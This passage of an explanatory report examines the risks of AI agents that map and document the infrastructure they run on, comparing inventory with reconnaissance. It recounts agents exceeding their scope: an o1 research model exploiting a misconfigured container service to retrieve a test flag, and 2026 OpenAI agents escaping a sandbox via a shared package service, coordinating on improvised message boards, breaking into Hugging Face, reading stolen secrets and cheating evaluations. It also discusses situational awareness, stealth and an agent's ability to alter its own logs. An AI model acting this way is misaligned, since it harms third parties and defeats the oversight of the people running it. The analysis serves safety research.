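# Risks of AI agents that map and document the infrastructure they run on

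## What infrastructure mapping involves and why agents are asked to do it

Infrastructure mapping means recording which machines, networks, cloud services, accounts and permissions an organisation's software runs on, and how they connect. The map may be a diagram, a list or a set of code files. Engineers have long made such maps by hand or with scanning programs. Organisations now also give the job to AI agents, which often run on one of the machines they map.

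Security teams and attackers both want these maps, because a record of what exists on a network and who may use it helps people defend the network or break into it. An agent that compiles the record also learns a good deal about the infrastructure it runs on. The risk is that the agent, or anyone who controls it or reads its notes, could misuse that knowledge.

### Infrastructure, and an example firm

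A server is a computer that runs programs for other computers, such as programs that send out web pages or store customer orders. Many firms rent servers from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft, which owns the data centres and lets customers create virtual machines, databases and file storage there within minutes. A firm's cloud account contains what it rents, identities for people and programs, and permissions that determine what each identity can do, such as read one database or delete any machine. A program proves its identity with a credential, meaning a password, key or token.

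Suppose a firm has 200 systems in one cloud account, including web servers, databases and storage areas. Nobody has a complete list, partly because the engineers who set up some of them have left. The firm asks an AI agent to document the account by listing every system with its owner, software version and settings, drawing a diagram of the connections, and writing corrected versions of the files that define the systems. Changing the systems themselves is outside the scope of the task.

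The agent runs on the firm's build server, the machine that turns programmers' code into working software and installs it on the other systems. The build server is one of the 200, so the agent is mapping the infrastructure from inside. The server also has unusually broad access, because it needs permission to change other systems to install software on them. An agent could plausibly run on such a machine. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, lists agents in automated deployment pipelines among the uses the agency might study.

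### The parts of an agent

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. An agent asked about a cloud account can inspect the account itself, rather than just explain what such accounts usually contain, as a chatbot would.

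An agent's model only produces output such as text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that output into actions. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) places the harness between the model and the environment, which is the files, databases and programs where the task happens. For example, if the model requests a list of the firm's databases, the harness checks whether the request needs a person's approval, runs the right tool, and adds the answer to the text that the model reads next. It also manages memory, so that the agent can resume after an interruption. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for the model's instructions and guardrails. Liu's wider meaning suits mapping better because it includes the software that handles everything the agent finds.

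Tools are the programs that the harness can run for the model. A mapping agent might have a network scanner, a way to query the cloud provider, and a file editor. The host machine matters too because, as Anthropic points out, the same agent has different data access and different stakes on a corporate laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone. On the build server, the agent runs alongside the firm's code and deployment tools.

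The last part is identity, meaning whose permissions the agent uses when it acts. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that people install on their own computers, such as OpenClaw. These run with the full privileges of whoever launches them, including access to files and stored credentials. Every component between the model and the machine has those privileges too, so no internal barrier contains a fault in one of them. Agents hosted by a cloud provider work differently. But if the example firm starts its agent under the account that installs software, the agent can change the firm's systems, even though its task only requires reading about them.

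### Network mapping

Network mapping establishes which machines exist and which can reach which. The agent runs a scanner that sends small messages to a range of network addresses and records the replies. *When Do Decision Models Help LLM-Driven Network Discovery?* (Örsdemir, Santos and colleagues, 2026) splits the work of finding machines into stages. The agent finds the live machines, then the open ports on each one, and then works out which program is using each port and which operating system the machine runs. A port is a numbered entry point where a program accepts connections. After each scan, the harness stores the findings, and the model reads them before it proposes the next scan.

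To scan a network, an agent needs a connection to it and permission to send traffic across it. A basic scan produces a list of machines and the services they offer, and doesn't require passwords for those machines or changes to their settings. However, the traffic can disturb fragile equipment, and Örsdemir and colleagues warn that an unchecked model may invent targets, repeat scans or issue unsafe commands.

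A scan shows only what the machine running it can reach. An agent scanning from the build server can't tell whether a web server can reach the payroll database. To find out, it has to scan from the web server or read the firewall rules, the settings that allow or block traffic between parts of a network.

The size of a network need not be much of an obstacle to mapping it. Örsdemir and colleagues simulated networks of 10, 100 and 1,000 machines and gave each run ten minutes. Every set-up they tried found all the live machines. Open ports were harder to find. A strong model that planned its scans one machine at a time found all of them in the smallest network, 52% in the middle one and about 5% in the largest. When the harness let the same model plan scans in batches, it found all the open ports at every size. The study treats discovery as the opening phase of an authorised hacking test, but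 the steps are much the same in a commissioned map. A bigger reservation is that the researchers calibrated the simulation on 30 small test machines and assumed the strong model's speed and error rate instead of measuring them. Even so, an agent could probably map 200 systems in minutes or hours.

### Inventory

An inventory lists components with their owners, versions and settings. In a cloud account, the agent can collect much of this by querying the provider's records, without contacting the machines. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* that a cloud has no central view of its own state. Each kind of resource has a separate query interface, and looking up a virtual machine's settings requires already knowing that the machine exists. The agent therefore needs read permission across many services, including the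 one that stores identities and permissions if the inventory is to show who can do what.

AWS sells an agent, Ops Agent (formerly DevOps Agent), that continuously maps a customer's infrastructure. According to AWS's *What is a DevOps Agent Topology?*, the agent scans the customer's accounts for machines, storage, networks and databases, then works out how they relate from configuration data, the definition files used to create them, and tags, which are labels that engineers attach to resources. If the customer connects its build pipeline, the agent also links each resource to the code and deployment process behind it. It produces an interactive diagram that operators can query in plain language. Since August 2026, they can also export the diagram as an image, structured data or diagram source text, according to AWS's *What's new*.

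None of this requires the agent to change anything. AWS advises customers to grant the agent read-only permissions, and leaves actions that create or modify resources switched off unless the customer enables them. AWS also cautions that the diagram does not show everything the agent can access, and that only the permissions on the agent's identity limit its access. For example, a database that someone built by hand and never tagged could be missing from the map even though the agent can read its settings.

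Microsoft's counterpart is the Azure SRE Agent, named after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. It diagnoses faults more than it draws diagrams, but it queries some of the same kinds of record. Its sources, according to Microsoft, include Resource Graph, which maps how a customer's resources fit together, and logs of configuration changes. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* says that each agent receives its own identity when it is created. The customer then gives it either Reader permissions, for read-only diagnosis, or Privileged permissions, for full operational access. An inventory requires only Reader permissions. These are the providers' accounts of their own products, and they show what the agents are built to do but not how complete the resulting maps are.

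### Infrastructure as code

Engineers increasingly describe infrastructure in text files and let a tool build it from them. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) explains that with a declarative tool, the files describe the desired end state and the tool works out the steps. Files for an imperative tool spell out the steps themselves. A declarative file might specify three web servers behind one public address. If only two exist, the tool creates the third.

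Three versions of the infrastructure then exist, as Yang and colleagues describe for Terraform, the most widely used of these tools. The definition files describe what engineers want, a state file holds the tool's last record of what it had built, and the third version is what actually exists in the cloud. These versions stop matching when someone makes a change without using the tool, typically because a service is failing at night and a direct fix is faster than editing code. Engineers call this mismatch drift. It can do damage later because the tool treats the files as correct and may undo the emergency fix the next time it runs.

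An agent on this job reads the definition files, which can also contain passwords and keys that someone left in them, and compares them with the live account. It then writes new or corrected code. This changes only text files, so the agent needs to change the infrastructure itself only if its job includes applying the code. Applying it can create machines, delete them or widen permissions. Terraform has one command to preview the changes and another to carry them out, so the example firm can have its agent write and preview the corrections and let an engineer decide whether to apply them.

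Yang and colleagues built an agent that works within that limit. It reads the cloud's log of changes, infers what somebody meant to do, and updates the code to match, using only tools that read and preview. They restricted the agent to these tools because it can't safely test guesses on a live cloud. Across 372 cases of drift in five real projects, the agent produced a correct update within three attempts 97% of the time, against 71% for an off-the-shelf agent. Both figures date from 2025, and newer models may well do better. For the example firm, the result means that an agent can do useful work on infrastructure code without the power to alter the infrastructure.

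The code still needs review before anyone applies it. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) compared seven models on 17 scenarios and found that valid syntax, an executable plan and compliance with security rules were partly independent, so code can build without errors and still leave a storage area open to the public.

### Why organisations want the map

Some organisations have to keep an inventory of their systems. Control CM-8 in NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security measures for US federal systems, sets out what this involves. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management*, a page from the US government programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, reproduces the text. The inventory must accurately reflect the system, include every component and count none twice, and the organisation must review and update it at an interval it sets. In its discussion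 of the control, reprinted in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-8*, NIST suggests recording software owners and version numbers and, for networked components, machine names and network addresses. Under another control, CM-12, organisations are asked to document where particular information is kept and who has access to the systems that hold it.

The security argument for such rules is that defenders cannot patch a machine they do not know they have. In 2022 the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a directive on asset visibility (CISA, 2022) that binds civilian federal agencies, and recommended its standards to everyone else. ITPro's *CISA issues fresh orders to polish security vulnerability detection in federal agencies* reported that the main requirement was automated asset discovery every seven days.

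Deadlines have tightened since. In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered agencies to identify and tag all the assets they manage or expose to the public, and noted that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and an attack on machines that lack it. Agencies must now fix a flaw within three days if it meets four criteria, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. One criterion is whether the affected machine is publicly exposed, which agencies cannot judge without a map. CyberScoop also cites Verizon figures showing that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, with a median time of 43 days. Better inventories would remove only part of that delay, because patches also need testing and staff, but a three-day deadline leaves little time to find the affected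 machines.

Operations teams want infrastructure maps because, when a service fails, they need to know what it depends on and what else will fail with it. At a large company, nobody knows all of this from memory. United Airlines, featured as a customer on AWS's product page, has more than 500 AWS accounts and 20,000 Lambda functions (small programs that run on demand). On the same page, Western Governors University credits the agent with cutting one investigation from an estimated two hours to 28 minutes. This is a single case from marketing material, but the kind of benefit is believable.

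Ordinary scanning programs have met some of these needs for years, but Örsdemir and colleagues argue that they can't infer context from partial findings or change course when a network looks unusual. For example, a script can report that a database exists, while an agent can also read the tags, the old change logs and the code that uses the database, and suggest that it belongs to the billing team. Agents are less predictable than scripts, however, because they choose each step from what they have just found instead of running steps someone wrote. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to grant an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions.

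## How inventory, reconnaissance and mapping from inside differ

The example firm's agent finds the machines on a network, notes what software they run and records who is allowed to do what. An intruder on the build server would want much the same information. Inventory and reconnaissance differ in who authorised the work, what it is for and what happens to the result. An agent that maps a system from inside also already has some of the access that an outside attacker would first have to obtain.

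Taking inventory means recording which components exist, with their owners, versions and settings, so that the people responsible for them can run and protect them. Reconnaissance means gathering information about systems to attack them, whether the attack is a crime or a test that the owner ordered. Mapping from inside means mapping a system that includes the machine, account or network the agent runs on. This term describes only the mapper's location, so both inventory and reconnaissance can happen from inside.

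### The same acts in attack and defence

MITRE, a US non-profit, publishes a catalogue of the techniques attackers use, grouped by the attacker's immediate goal. The *Reconnaissance* group covers information that helps an attacker plan, such as the layout of a network, the addresses in use, the software on each machine and the firewalls in front of them. The *Discovery* group covers what intruders try to learn once they are inside. Its 34 techniques include listing accounts, finding other machines, reading software versions, searching for cloud databases and storage, and working out which users have elevated permissions. Intruders often do this with tools that come with the operating system, so they may run the same programs that administrators use every day.

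MITRE also publishes a catalogue for defenders, and its *Model* section contains 27 techniques for learning about the systems an organisation has to protect. Several correspond closely to entries in the attackers' catalogue, and "Software Discovery" appears in both. The example firm's task could involve all four activities below.

| What the agent records | Name as an attack technique | Name as a defensive technique |
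|---|---|---|
| Software and versions on each machine | Software Discovery | Software Inventory, or Software Discovery |
| Machines on the network | Remote System Discovery | Network Node Inventory, or System Discovery |
| Who holds which permissions | Permission Groups Discovery | Access Modeling |
| Which traffic the firewalls allow | Network Security Appliances | Network Traffic Policy Mapping |

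Inventory and reconnaissance only partly overlap. Some attackers check whether a machine is a sandbox, so that their malware can stay inactive there, or read its language settings to avoid countries whose police they fear. An inventory doesn't need either check. But an inventory is supposed to cover every component, while an attacker can stop after finding one way in, so a good inventory can contain more than most reconnaissance would find.

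### Authority, purpose and use of the result

Security testers who have permission to act like attackers may run the same network scan for different purposes. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) lists several uses for the results: picking targets for a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in), mapping the network, working out how its firewalls are set up, and looking for weaknesses.

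Testers get their authority from an agreement made beforehand, called the rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) defines as the detailed guidelines and constraints for carrying out a test. In Scarfone and colleagues' template, the agreement lists the systems that testers may examine, the tools they may use, the places they may work from, and an "exclude list" of systems they must leave alone. Permission to scan one network therefore doesn't extend to others, even if the tester's machine can reach them.

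The difference between inventory and reconnaissance depends on purpose as well as authority. A hired tester has permission but is still doing reconnaissance, because the point is to attack. An engineer who scans another department's network without asking, just to finish a spreadsheet, is making an inventory without authority. The same distinction applies to agents. In *From Capabilities to Performance*, Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) gave models such as GPT-4 tasks on deliberately vulnerable practice machines, starting with network scans and moving on to break-ins. Those models are out of date and their success rates matter little now, but the study illustrates assigned reconnaissance, which starts with the same steps as a commissioned map and then proceeds to an attack.

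Someone watching the network can't tell a permitted scan from a hostile one. The guide by Scarfone and colleagues describes covert testing, which senior managers approve without the IT staff knowing, so the staff see what looks like a real attack. The guide also advises testers to keep a step-by-step log of their actions, partly so that the organisation can distinguish them from a genuine attacker. This would be unnecessary if hostile scans looked different, and the same advice applies to distinguishing an agent's permitted scans from other scans.

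An agent's purpose is harder to identify than a tester's. The firm has a purpose in commissioning the map, and the agent has an immediate goal at each step, such as finding out why a server doesn't respond. These goals usually serve the firm's purpose, but they can stop doing so if the agent hits an obstacle, misreads its instructions or treats an attacker's text as an instruction. Its scan records may look the same either way, at least for a while.

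An inventory can be put to a different use after it is finished. Scarfone and colleagues warn that details of a network's architecture, settings, security controls and weaknesses would give an attacker "a blueprint and roadmap" for breaking in. They also note that testers don't always need to scan for targets, because the organisation may already have an inventory to start from. An attacker who obtained that inventory could start from it too. Knowing that the firm had good reasons and proper authority to commission it is therefore little help in judging how much harm the file would do if it leaked.

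### Mapping from outside and from inside

Security testers have long distinguished external from internal testing. In external testing, as Scarfone and colleagues describe it, testers work from outside the organisation's defences, usually from the internet. They often begin with public records and then scan whatever is visible through the firewalls. In internal testing, they work from the organisation's own network and play a trusted insider, or an attacker who has already got past the outer defences. They often receive an ordinary user's account, and sometimes an administrator's, and try to gain more access. Scans from inside usually find more weaknesses because fewer barriers block them.

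The NIST guide advises that if the same people do both internal and external tests, they should normally do the external one first. Even trusted testers who did the internal test first would learn details of the network's design and settings that a real outsider wouldn't have, which would make the external test less valid.

Crossing the two distinctions gives four cases:

| | Mapper outside the mapped system | Mapper inside the mapped system |
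|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A contractor lists the firm's web servers from the internet so that engineers can patch them. | The firm's agent runs on the build server and documents all 200 systems, including the build server. |
| Reconnaissance | A criminal scans the firm's public addresses for a way in. | An intruder who controls a web server looks for databases that it can reach. |

MITRE uses "reconnaissance" more narrowly than the table does. Its Reconnaissance category mostly covers planning an attack, and it would put the intruder on the web server under Discovery. In the table, both are reconnaissance because both involve gathering information for an attack, and the columns show the attacker's position. A hired tester could belong in either of the bottom cells.

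Being inside and having access often go together, but an agent can have one without the other, which can blur the line between the columns. Suppose the firm's agent runs on a software vendor's machines and reads the firm's cloud account through an identity the firm created for it. By the definition above, it maps from outside, because its map doesn't include the machine, account or network it runs on. But it has more access to the firm's databases than an agent on a web server with no credentials would.

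### The argument that mapping from inside is riskier

The case for treating the top right cell as a special risk has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent holds an identity that the mapped system accepts.
2. The map shows what that identity can reach.
3. The map may also show the agent's own limits and supervision.
4. So the same facts are of more use to the agent, or to someone who controls it, than to an outsider.

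The conclusion is about how useful the map is and doesn't imply that the agent wants to misuse it. It would hold equally if an attacker had misled the agent with text planted in a file.

#### The agent holds a valid identity

A mapping agent on the build server already has access that an attacker would normally have to steal, especially if it runs under the deployment account, which installs software. MITRE describes intruders who use stolen credentials to open a cloud provider's dashboard, where they can view an organisation's assets and security findings. An agent with read access can often query the same records legitimately.

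How much this matters depends on what the identity allows. Even the read-only access that an inventory requires may expose customer data. The premise also applies to some agents that map from outside, since the agent on the vendor's machines holds a valid identity too. It therefore supports a warning about agents with valid identities in general, though agents that map from inside are the most common case.

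#### The map shows what that identity can reach

This holds if the map covers permissions or connections and the agent can tell which identity is its own. A list of machine names and software versions wouldn't be enough. Suppose the example firm's map records that the deployment account can read the payroll database's backups, although nobody intended this. An agent running under that account could learn of a route to payroll data that it had never needed. Security teams use attack graphs, which link such facts into possible routes through a system, to find these unintended routes before an attacker does.

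The map will probably contain errors. Scarfone and colleagues caution that network discovery results are seldom completely accurate. Machines that are off during a scan don't appear, firewalls hide others, and a careful administrator can make a program misreport its version. A cloud inventory has different gaps, such as the untagged database that AWS's diagram may omit. These errors make the map less useful to an attacker, but they matter less than they would to an outsider, because an agent inside can test a doubtful entry by trying to connect. If that attempt goes beyond the agent's task, the mapping has turned into probing.

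#### The map may show the agent's own limits and supervision

The intruder techniques that MITRE groups under Discovery include finding the security software on a machine, the logging services in a cloud account and the signs that a machine is a sandbox. A thorough inventory would cover many of the same things for ordinary reasons, since the logging service is a component, the firewall has settings, and the log storage has an owner and a list of accounts that may write to it. If the agent's own account is on that list, the map shows that the agent could alter the record of its own actions.

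An agent may have to get this knowledge from outside the model. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) points out that a model has no built-in sense of the machine it runs on. The computation is the same on an ordinary server as in a protected hardware environment that keeps its contents private, so any evidence about the surroundings has to arrive in the text the model reads. A map provides a large amount of such text.

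A map of the infrastructure may not reveal how the agent is supervised. The firm could keep the agent's activity logs in a separate cloud account that the agent doesn't map and can't query, so even a complete map of the main account might reveal nothing about who reviews the agent's work. An old configuration file could also mislead the agent by describing monitoring that no longer exists or leaving out monitoring that does. *Security awareness in LLM agents* contrasts a gullible agent, which accepts a claim that its environment is private and speaks freely, with a sceptical one that stays guarded. A mapping agent faces a similar choice about whether to trust the file. Knowledge of supervision doesn't always add to the risk, because an agent that learns it is closely supervised might behave more carefully.

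This premise depends more than the other two on the agent being inside the system it maps, because an outside agent has no host, supervisor or logs of its own work there to discover.

#### Are the same facts more useful from inside?

Many facts in an infrastructure map are more useful to the agent that made it than to an outsider who steals it. For example, an outsider who read the entry about the payroll backups would still have to enter the firm's network and then take over the deployment account. The agent already has equivalent access. It lacked only the knowledge that the backups were within reach, which the map supplies.

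This conclusion is too broad, however, because some inventory entries are more useful to an outsider. A list of internet-facing web servers that run outdated software is valuable to someone looking for a way in, but may add little for an agent already on the build server. An outsider who has the map can also study it elsewhere for months without anyone in the firm noticing, while an agent's actions may leave traces in logs. The conclusion does hold for facts about internal permissions, connections and supervision, which are worth more to an agent that already has a position and an identity inside. An inventory collects many such facts.

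### Short-lived and nearly empty hosts

One objection is that many agents run where there is little to find. *TraceBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can trace the causes of faults from measurements over time, is typical of much agent work. Each run takes place in its own container, a lightweight environment isolated from other programs on the same machine. The agent gets a terminal and a set of Python tools, but no internet connection. An agent that mapped such a host would find little besides the tools and the task files.

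The objection is sound for agents in general but applies less to mapping agents, because a mapping job requires access to whatever the agent has to map. The firm could start its agent in a fresh container every morning and delete the container at night. To document 200 systems, the agent would still need a network connection, a cloud identity or both, so each new container would have the same access. The host's access is what matters, and it can be wide even when the host's disk is almost empty.

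One advantage of short-lived hosts is that whatever the agent learned and stored only on the host disappears with it. This helps less in a mapping task, because the purpose is to produce a lasting record.

### The o1 case of September 2024

A further objection is that a capable agent might learn the same facts without being asked to make a map, in which case commissioning one would add little risk. OpenAI's *o1 system card*, the safety document that accompanied its o1 models in September 2024, describes an early and widely discussed example. It involved a single run by a research version of o1-preview that lacked the safety training OpenAI gave the released model.

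OpenAI had given the model a standard hacking exercise, in which the player breaks into a vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The program was meant to run in a separate container, but a bug in the test system prevented the container from starting. When the model couldn't connect to it, the model suspected a fault in how the network looked up machine names. It scanned the network for the container and instead found a service for managing containers on the virtual machine that hosted the test. A configuration mistake had left that service open to the model.

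The model used the service to list the containers on the host and identified the broken one. It briefly tried to find out why that container had failed to start. When it couldn't repair the container, it used the same service to start a new copy, with a changed start-up instruction that made the copy print the hidden text in its logs. The model read the text there and so completed the exercise without exploiting the weakness that the exercise was about.

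The case is useful partly because it fits awkwardly into the four-cell table. The overall task was authorised reconnaissance followed by an attack, but the scan began as troubleshooting, which an engineer completing an inventory might also have done. The model then used the results to take a shortcut in the attack, so its purpose for the same facts changed within a single run. It was working from inside, since the host it found was the one running its own test. As for authority, OpenAI had designed the exercise around a weakness in the target container, so the management service on the host was not part of the intended route.

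OpenAI judged the behaviour benign and within the range of system administration and troubleshooting that it expects from its models. It also saw "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different final goals may seek the same intermediate ones, such as access or resources. When the model couldn't reach its goal in the ordinary way, it gained access to the host and used that access to reach the goal. OpenAI added that its test system didn't rely on the container or virtual machine boundaries for security and stayed secure throughout. Both readings seem fair, because the model harmed no one but used control over its surroundings that nobody had meant to give it.

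The case gives some support to the objection, because the model found the service although nobody had asked it for a map. It also suggests that the argument about identity needs correcting, because an agent without a powerful identity may still be able to reach more than its owner thinks. The system card describes no stolen credential, and access to the right network and a configuration mistake were enough.

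Even so, the model found the service only because something else had broken. An agent with a mapping task would have permission to scan for such services, would do so routinely on every machine in scope, and would record them where later agents and people could find them. Commissioning a map therefore makes this kind of discovery more likely and more complete, though it is unclear how much it adds for a very capable model.

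The case is dated, and models have improved a lot since. OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity risk as low. The released o1-preview, which performed about as well as the research version on these exercises, solved 43% of those at high-school level and none at university level. The case is also a single run of an unreleased model in a hacking exercise, where looking for an unexpected way in was close to what the task required. An agent that documents a cloud account has no hidden text to retrieve, and the case doesn't show how often such an agent would use what it finds.

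### What models can work out about their own deployment

Researchers also test more directly for situational awareness, which is a model's ability to work out its circumstances, including whether it is being tested, how its surroundings work and what oversight it faces. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, solved 3 of 11 challenges in situational awareness and 1 of 4 in stealth, meaning the ability to act without overseers noticing.

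Google tests the two abilities together because its researchers argue that a model would need both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans to do severe damage by sabotaging code, research or decisions. On that view, an agent that understood its surroundings but couldn't hide its actions would be less dangerous than one that could do both.

The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* introduced "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but fall below its most serious category. One of these levels covers stealth and situational awareness. Google can still accept the risk from a model that reaches this level if its safeguards reduce the risk enough, or if it considers the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make these abilities dangerous. The change shows that Google now takes these abilities seriously enough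 to set a threshold for them, but it isn't evidence that any particular model has reached it.

Other work examines whether models can tell a test from real use. The survey *AI Awareness* (2025) reports that leading models can accurately tell whether they are under review or serving users, and adjust their answers accordingly. According to *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), Needham and colleagues found that models could distinguish evaluation from deployment well above chance, even after researchers had removed the explicit signs. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a newer test, divides awareness into 15 functions, one of which is identifying the model's current stage, such as fine-tuning (further training on new examples), evaluation or deployment.

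These results conflict less than they may seem to, because a model can recognize that a question looks like a test question without being able to identify which account it runs under or where its logs go. A mapping task would provide the second kind of knowledge, which Google's challenges come closer to testing. But Gemini 3 Pro's score is more than a year old, and models have advanced quickly since.

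Any such score is also hard to apply to the example firm. The tests measure what a model can find out or infer about its situation, largely by its own efforts. The firm's agent relies less on inference because the firm has given it the scanner, the read permissions and the instruction to describe everything. A model that would do badly at working out how it is monitored could read the answer in the cloud records. A low situational awareness score is therefore only limited reassurance for the firm, while a high one would mean that withholding the map protects less than the firm might hope.

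A more direct experiment would compare two copies of the same agent on the same host. One would receive a finished map, and the other would know only what it discovered during an unrelated task. If both could reach the same systems and knew equally well how the firm supervised them, commissioning the map would have added little risk. A large gap between the two copies would support the argument that mapping from inside carries a risk of its own.

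## Whether agents stay within the task they were given

Mapping gives an agent knowledge that it could use to go beyond its task, so the risk depends a good deal on whether agents stay within their tasks. They usually do, but in 2026 agents under test at OpenAI and elsewhere broke into systems that nobody had asked them to touch. The best-documented case began when agents couldn't open a file. None of these agents was assigned to map infrastructure, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence about agents like the example firm's.

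### Permission and scope

An agent's permissions can be wider than its scope (what the person who set the task has authorised). The example firm's agent runs under the deployment account, but its task is only to document the systems. If the agent deletes an old database because it looks unused, it will pass every technical check but still exceed its scope.

An agent's permissions can also be narrower than the scope of its task. The firm wants the payroll database in its inventory, but the agent's account may not be allowed to read that database's settings. The agent could write "no access" and move on, or ask someone. It could also look for another way in, such as a password that an engineer left in an old configuration file. The password would work, and the database would record an ordinary login, although nobody had authorised the agent to use that password. Several of the 2026 cases started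 with a legitimate task that the agent had no permitted way to finish.

### Ability and inclination

Researchers usually measure an agent's hacking ability by telling it to break into a practice network and recording how far it gets. Because the agent is told to break in, the score is little help in predicting its inclination to hack, such as whether it would break into a payroll database while compiling a list of servers.

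To measure an agent's inclination to exceed its task, researchers need a task with limits and an agent that has both an opportunity and a reason to cross them. Almost any agent will look obedient if it lacks either one. Ability still affects the result, because a weak agent may try to get into a system and fail unnoticed. A more capable agent with the same inclination can do more damage.

The fix also depends on whether the agent knows that it is overstepping. A clearer instruction may solve the problem if the agent misread a vague one, but it may not be enough if the agent understands the limit and crosses it anyway.

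### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the behaviour to training runs that spring.

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in containers. Many of these had no direct internet connection, but the agents still needed to install software. OpenAI therefore ran Artifactory, a program that stores copies of software packages and fetches new ones from outside. Agents in separate containers used the same Artifactory service, many of them with the same credential, so they could use it to leave things for one another. Because the service could connect to the internet, it was also a possible outbound route for agents that had no direct connection.

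#### Blocked tasks and shared notes

On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so it couldn't open them. OpenAI hadn't intended the task to be impossible. The agent spent a long time looking for a solution and tried to get the package service to reach the files. The attempt failed, but it left a file on the service.

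Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, and left a note on the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May, other agents that were probing the service found such notes and added their own. The notes grew into what OpenAI calls a message board.

The agents could do this without exploiting a weakness because the shared credential already let them write to the service. But OpenAI had supplied the credential for installing software, so the board was outside their scope.

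By 26 May, agents had exploited a weakness to reach the internet through the package service, partly by using information from the notes. An OpenAI team noticed some of the message-board activity and the forbidden internet access around the same time, but the behaviour continued.

Agents also left notes outside OpenAI's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board to share tips for cheating on evaluation tasks. OpenAI called the episode misalignment, meaning that an AI system fails to follow human intentions.

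#### The port-sweep alert of 27 June

On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator access to the package service. The test measures whether a model can turn known weaknesses in software into working attacks, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The next day, a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, which is a scan for open ports across a network.

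Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run. They also found that the agents were using the package service as an improvised message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The sweep is the part of the early incident that most resembles mapping. The monitoring tool detected it and staff identified the run responsible, but they misjudged how serious it was. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

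The agents stayed so active that the package service became unavailable on 4 July. Investigators then discovered the administrator-level break-in. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it, stopped giving new research runs the shared credential, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. Its incident-response leaders still did not know that the message board existed or how much the contact between agents mattered.

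#### The spread to Hugging Face

On 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service and set up new message boards. The fullest account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI.

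The main board began when one agent decided its ExploitGym task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

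The agents thought Hugging Face might hold material related to their tests. According to METR, most wanted to learn how the scoring worked so they could pass tasks they believed they couldn't solve. On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early on 11 July, an agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal information, including production credentials. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join in.

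That afternoon, agents began running their own code on Hugging Face's machines. In under 13 hours, they went from one foothold to administrative access across several clusters (groups of machines managed as one system). They eventually ran code on 41 production workers (programs that process datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents also mapped Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI describes one that used a stolen credential to list about 54 clusters and other destinations, and gained read-only inventory access to a cluster. Others worked out how Hugging Face had arranged its production databases. The example firm's agent would do similar work with permission.

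Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests on 20 July and announced the connection the next day.

#### OpenAI's own cluster

Agents also attacked OpenAI's infrastructure. On 19 July, some of them gained full control of a machine that ran the package service and then of the cluster it belonged to. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for security tools, and created public entry points that might have exposed part of the internal infrastructure to the internet.

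OpenAI treats this as a separate chain of events that didn't contribute to the Hugging Face break-in. But the two overlapped. In a separate run that day, agents built on a different model regained administrator access to the package service with key material that earlier agents had left there.

A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity involving identities at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. Between those times, the agents read the secrets and took over the machine. The alert did lead staff to end the test this time, but detection alone was too slow to prevent serious escalation.

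### What the agents understood about their scope

ExploitGym instructed each agent to attack its target through one specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail the task. METR found that agents often recognised they were doing something unintended, and it found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but carried on because its task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it.

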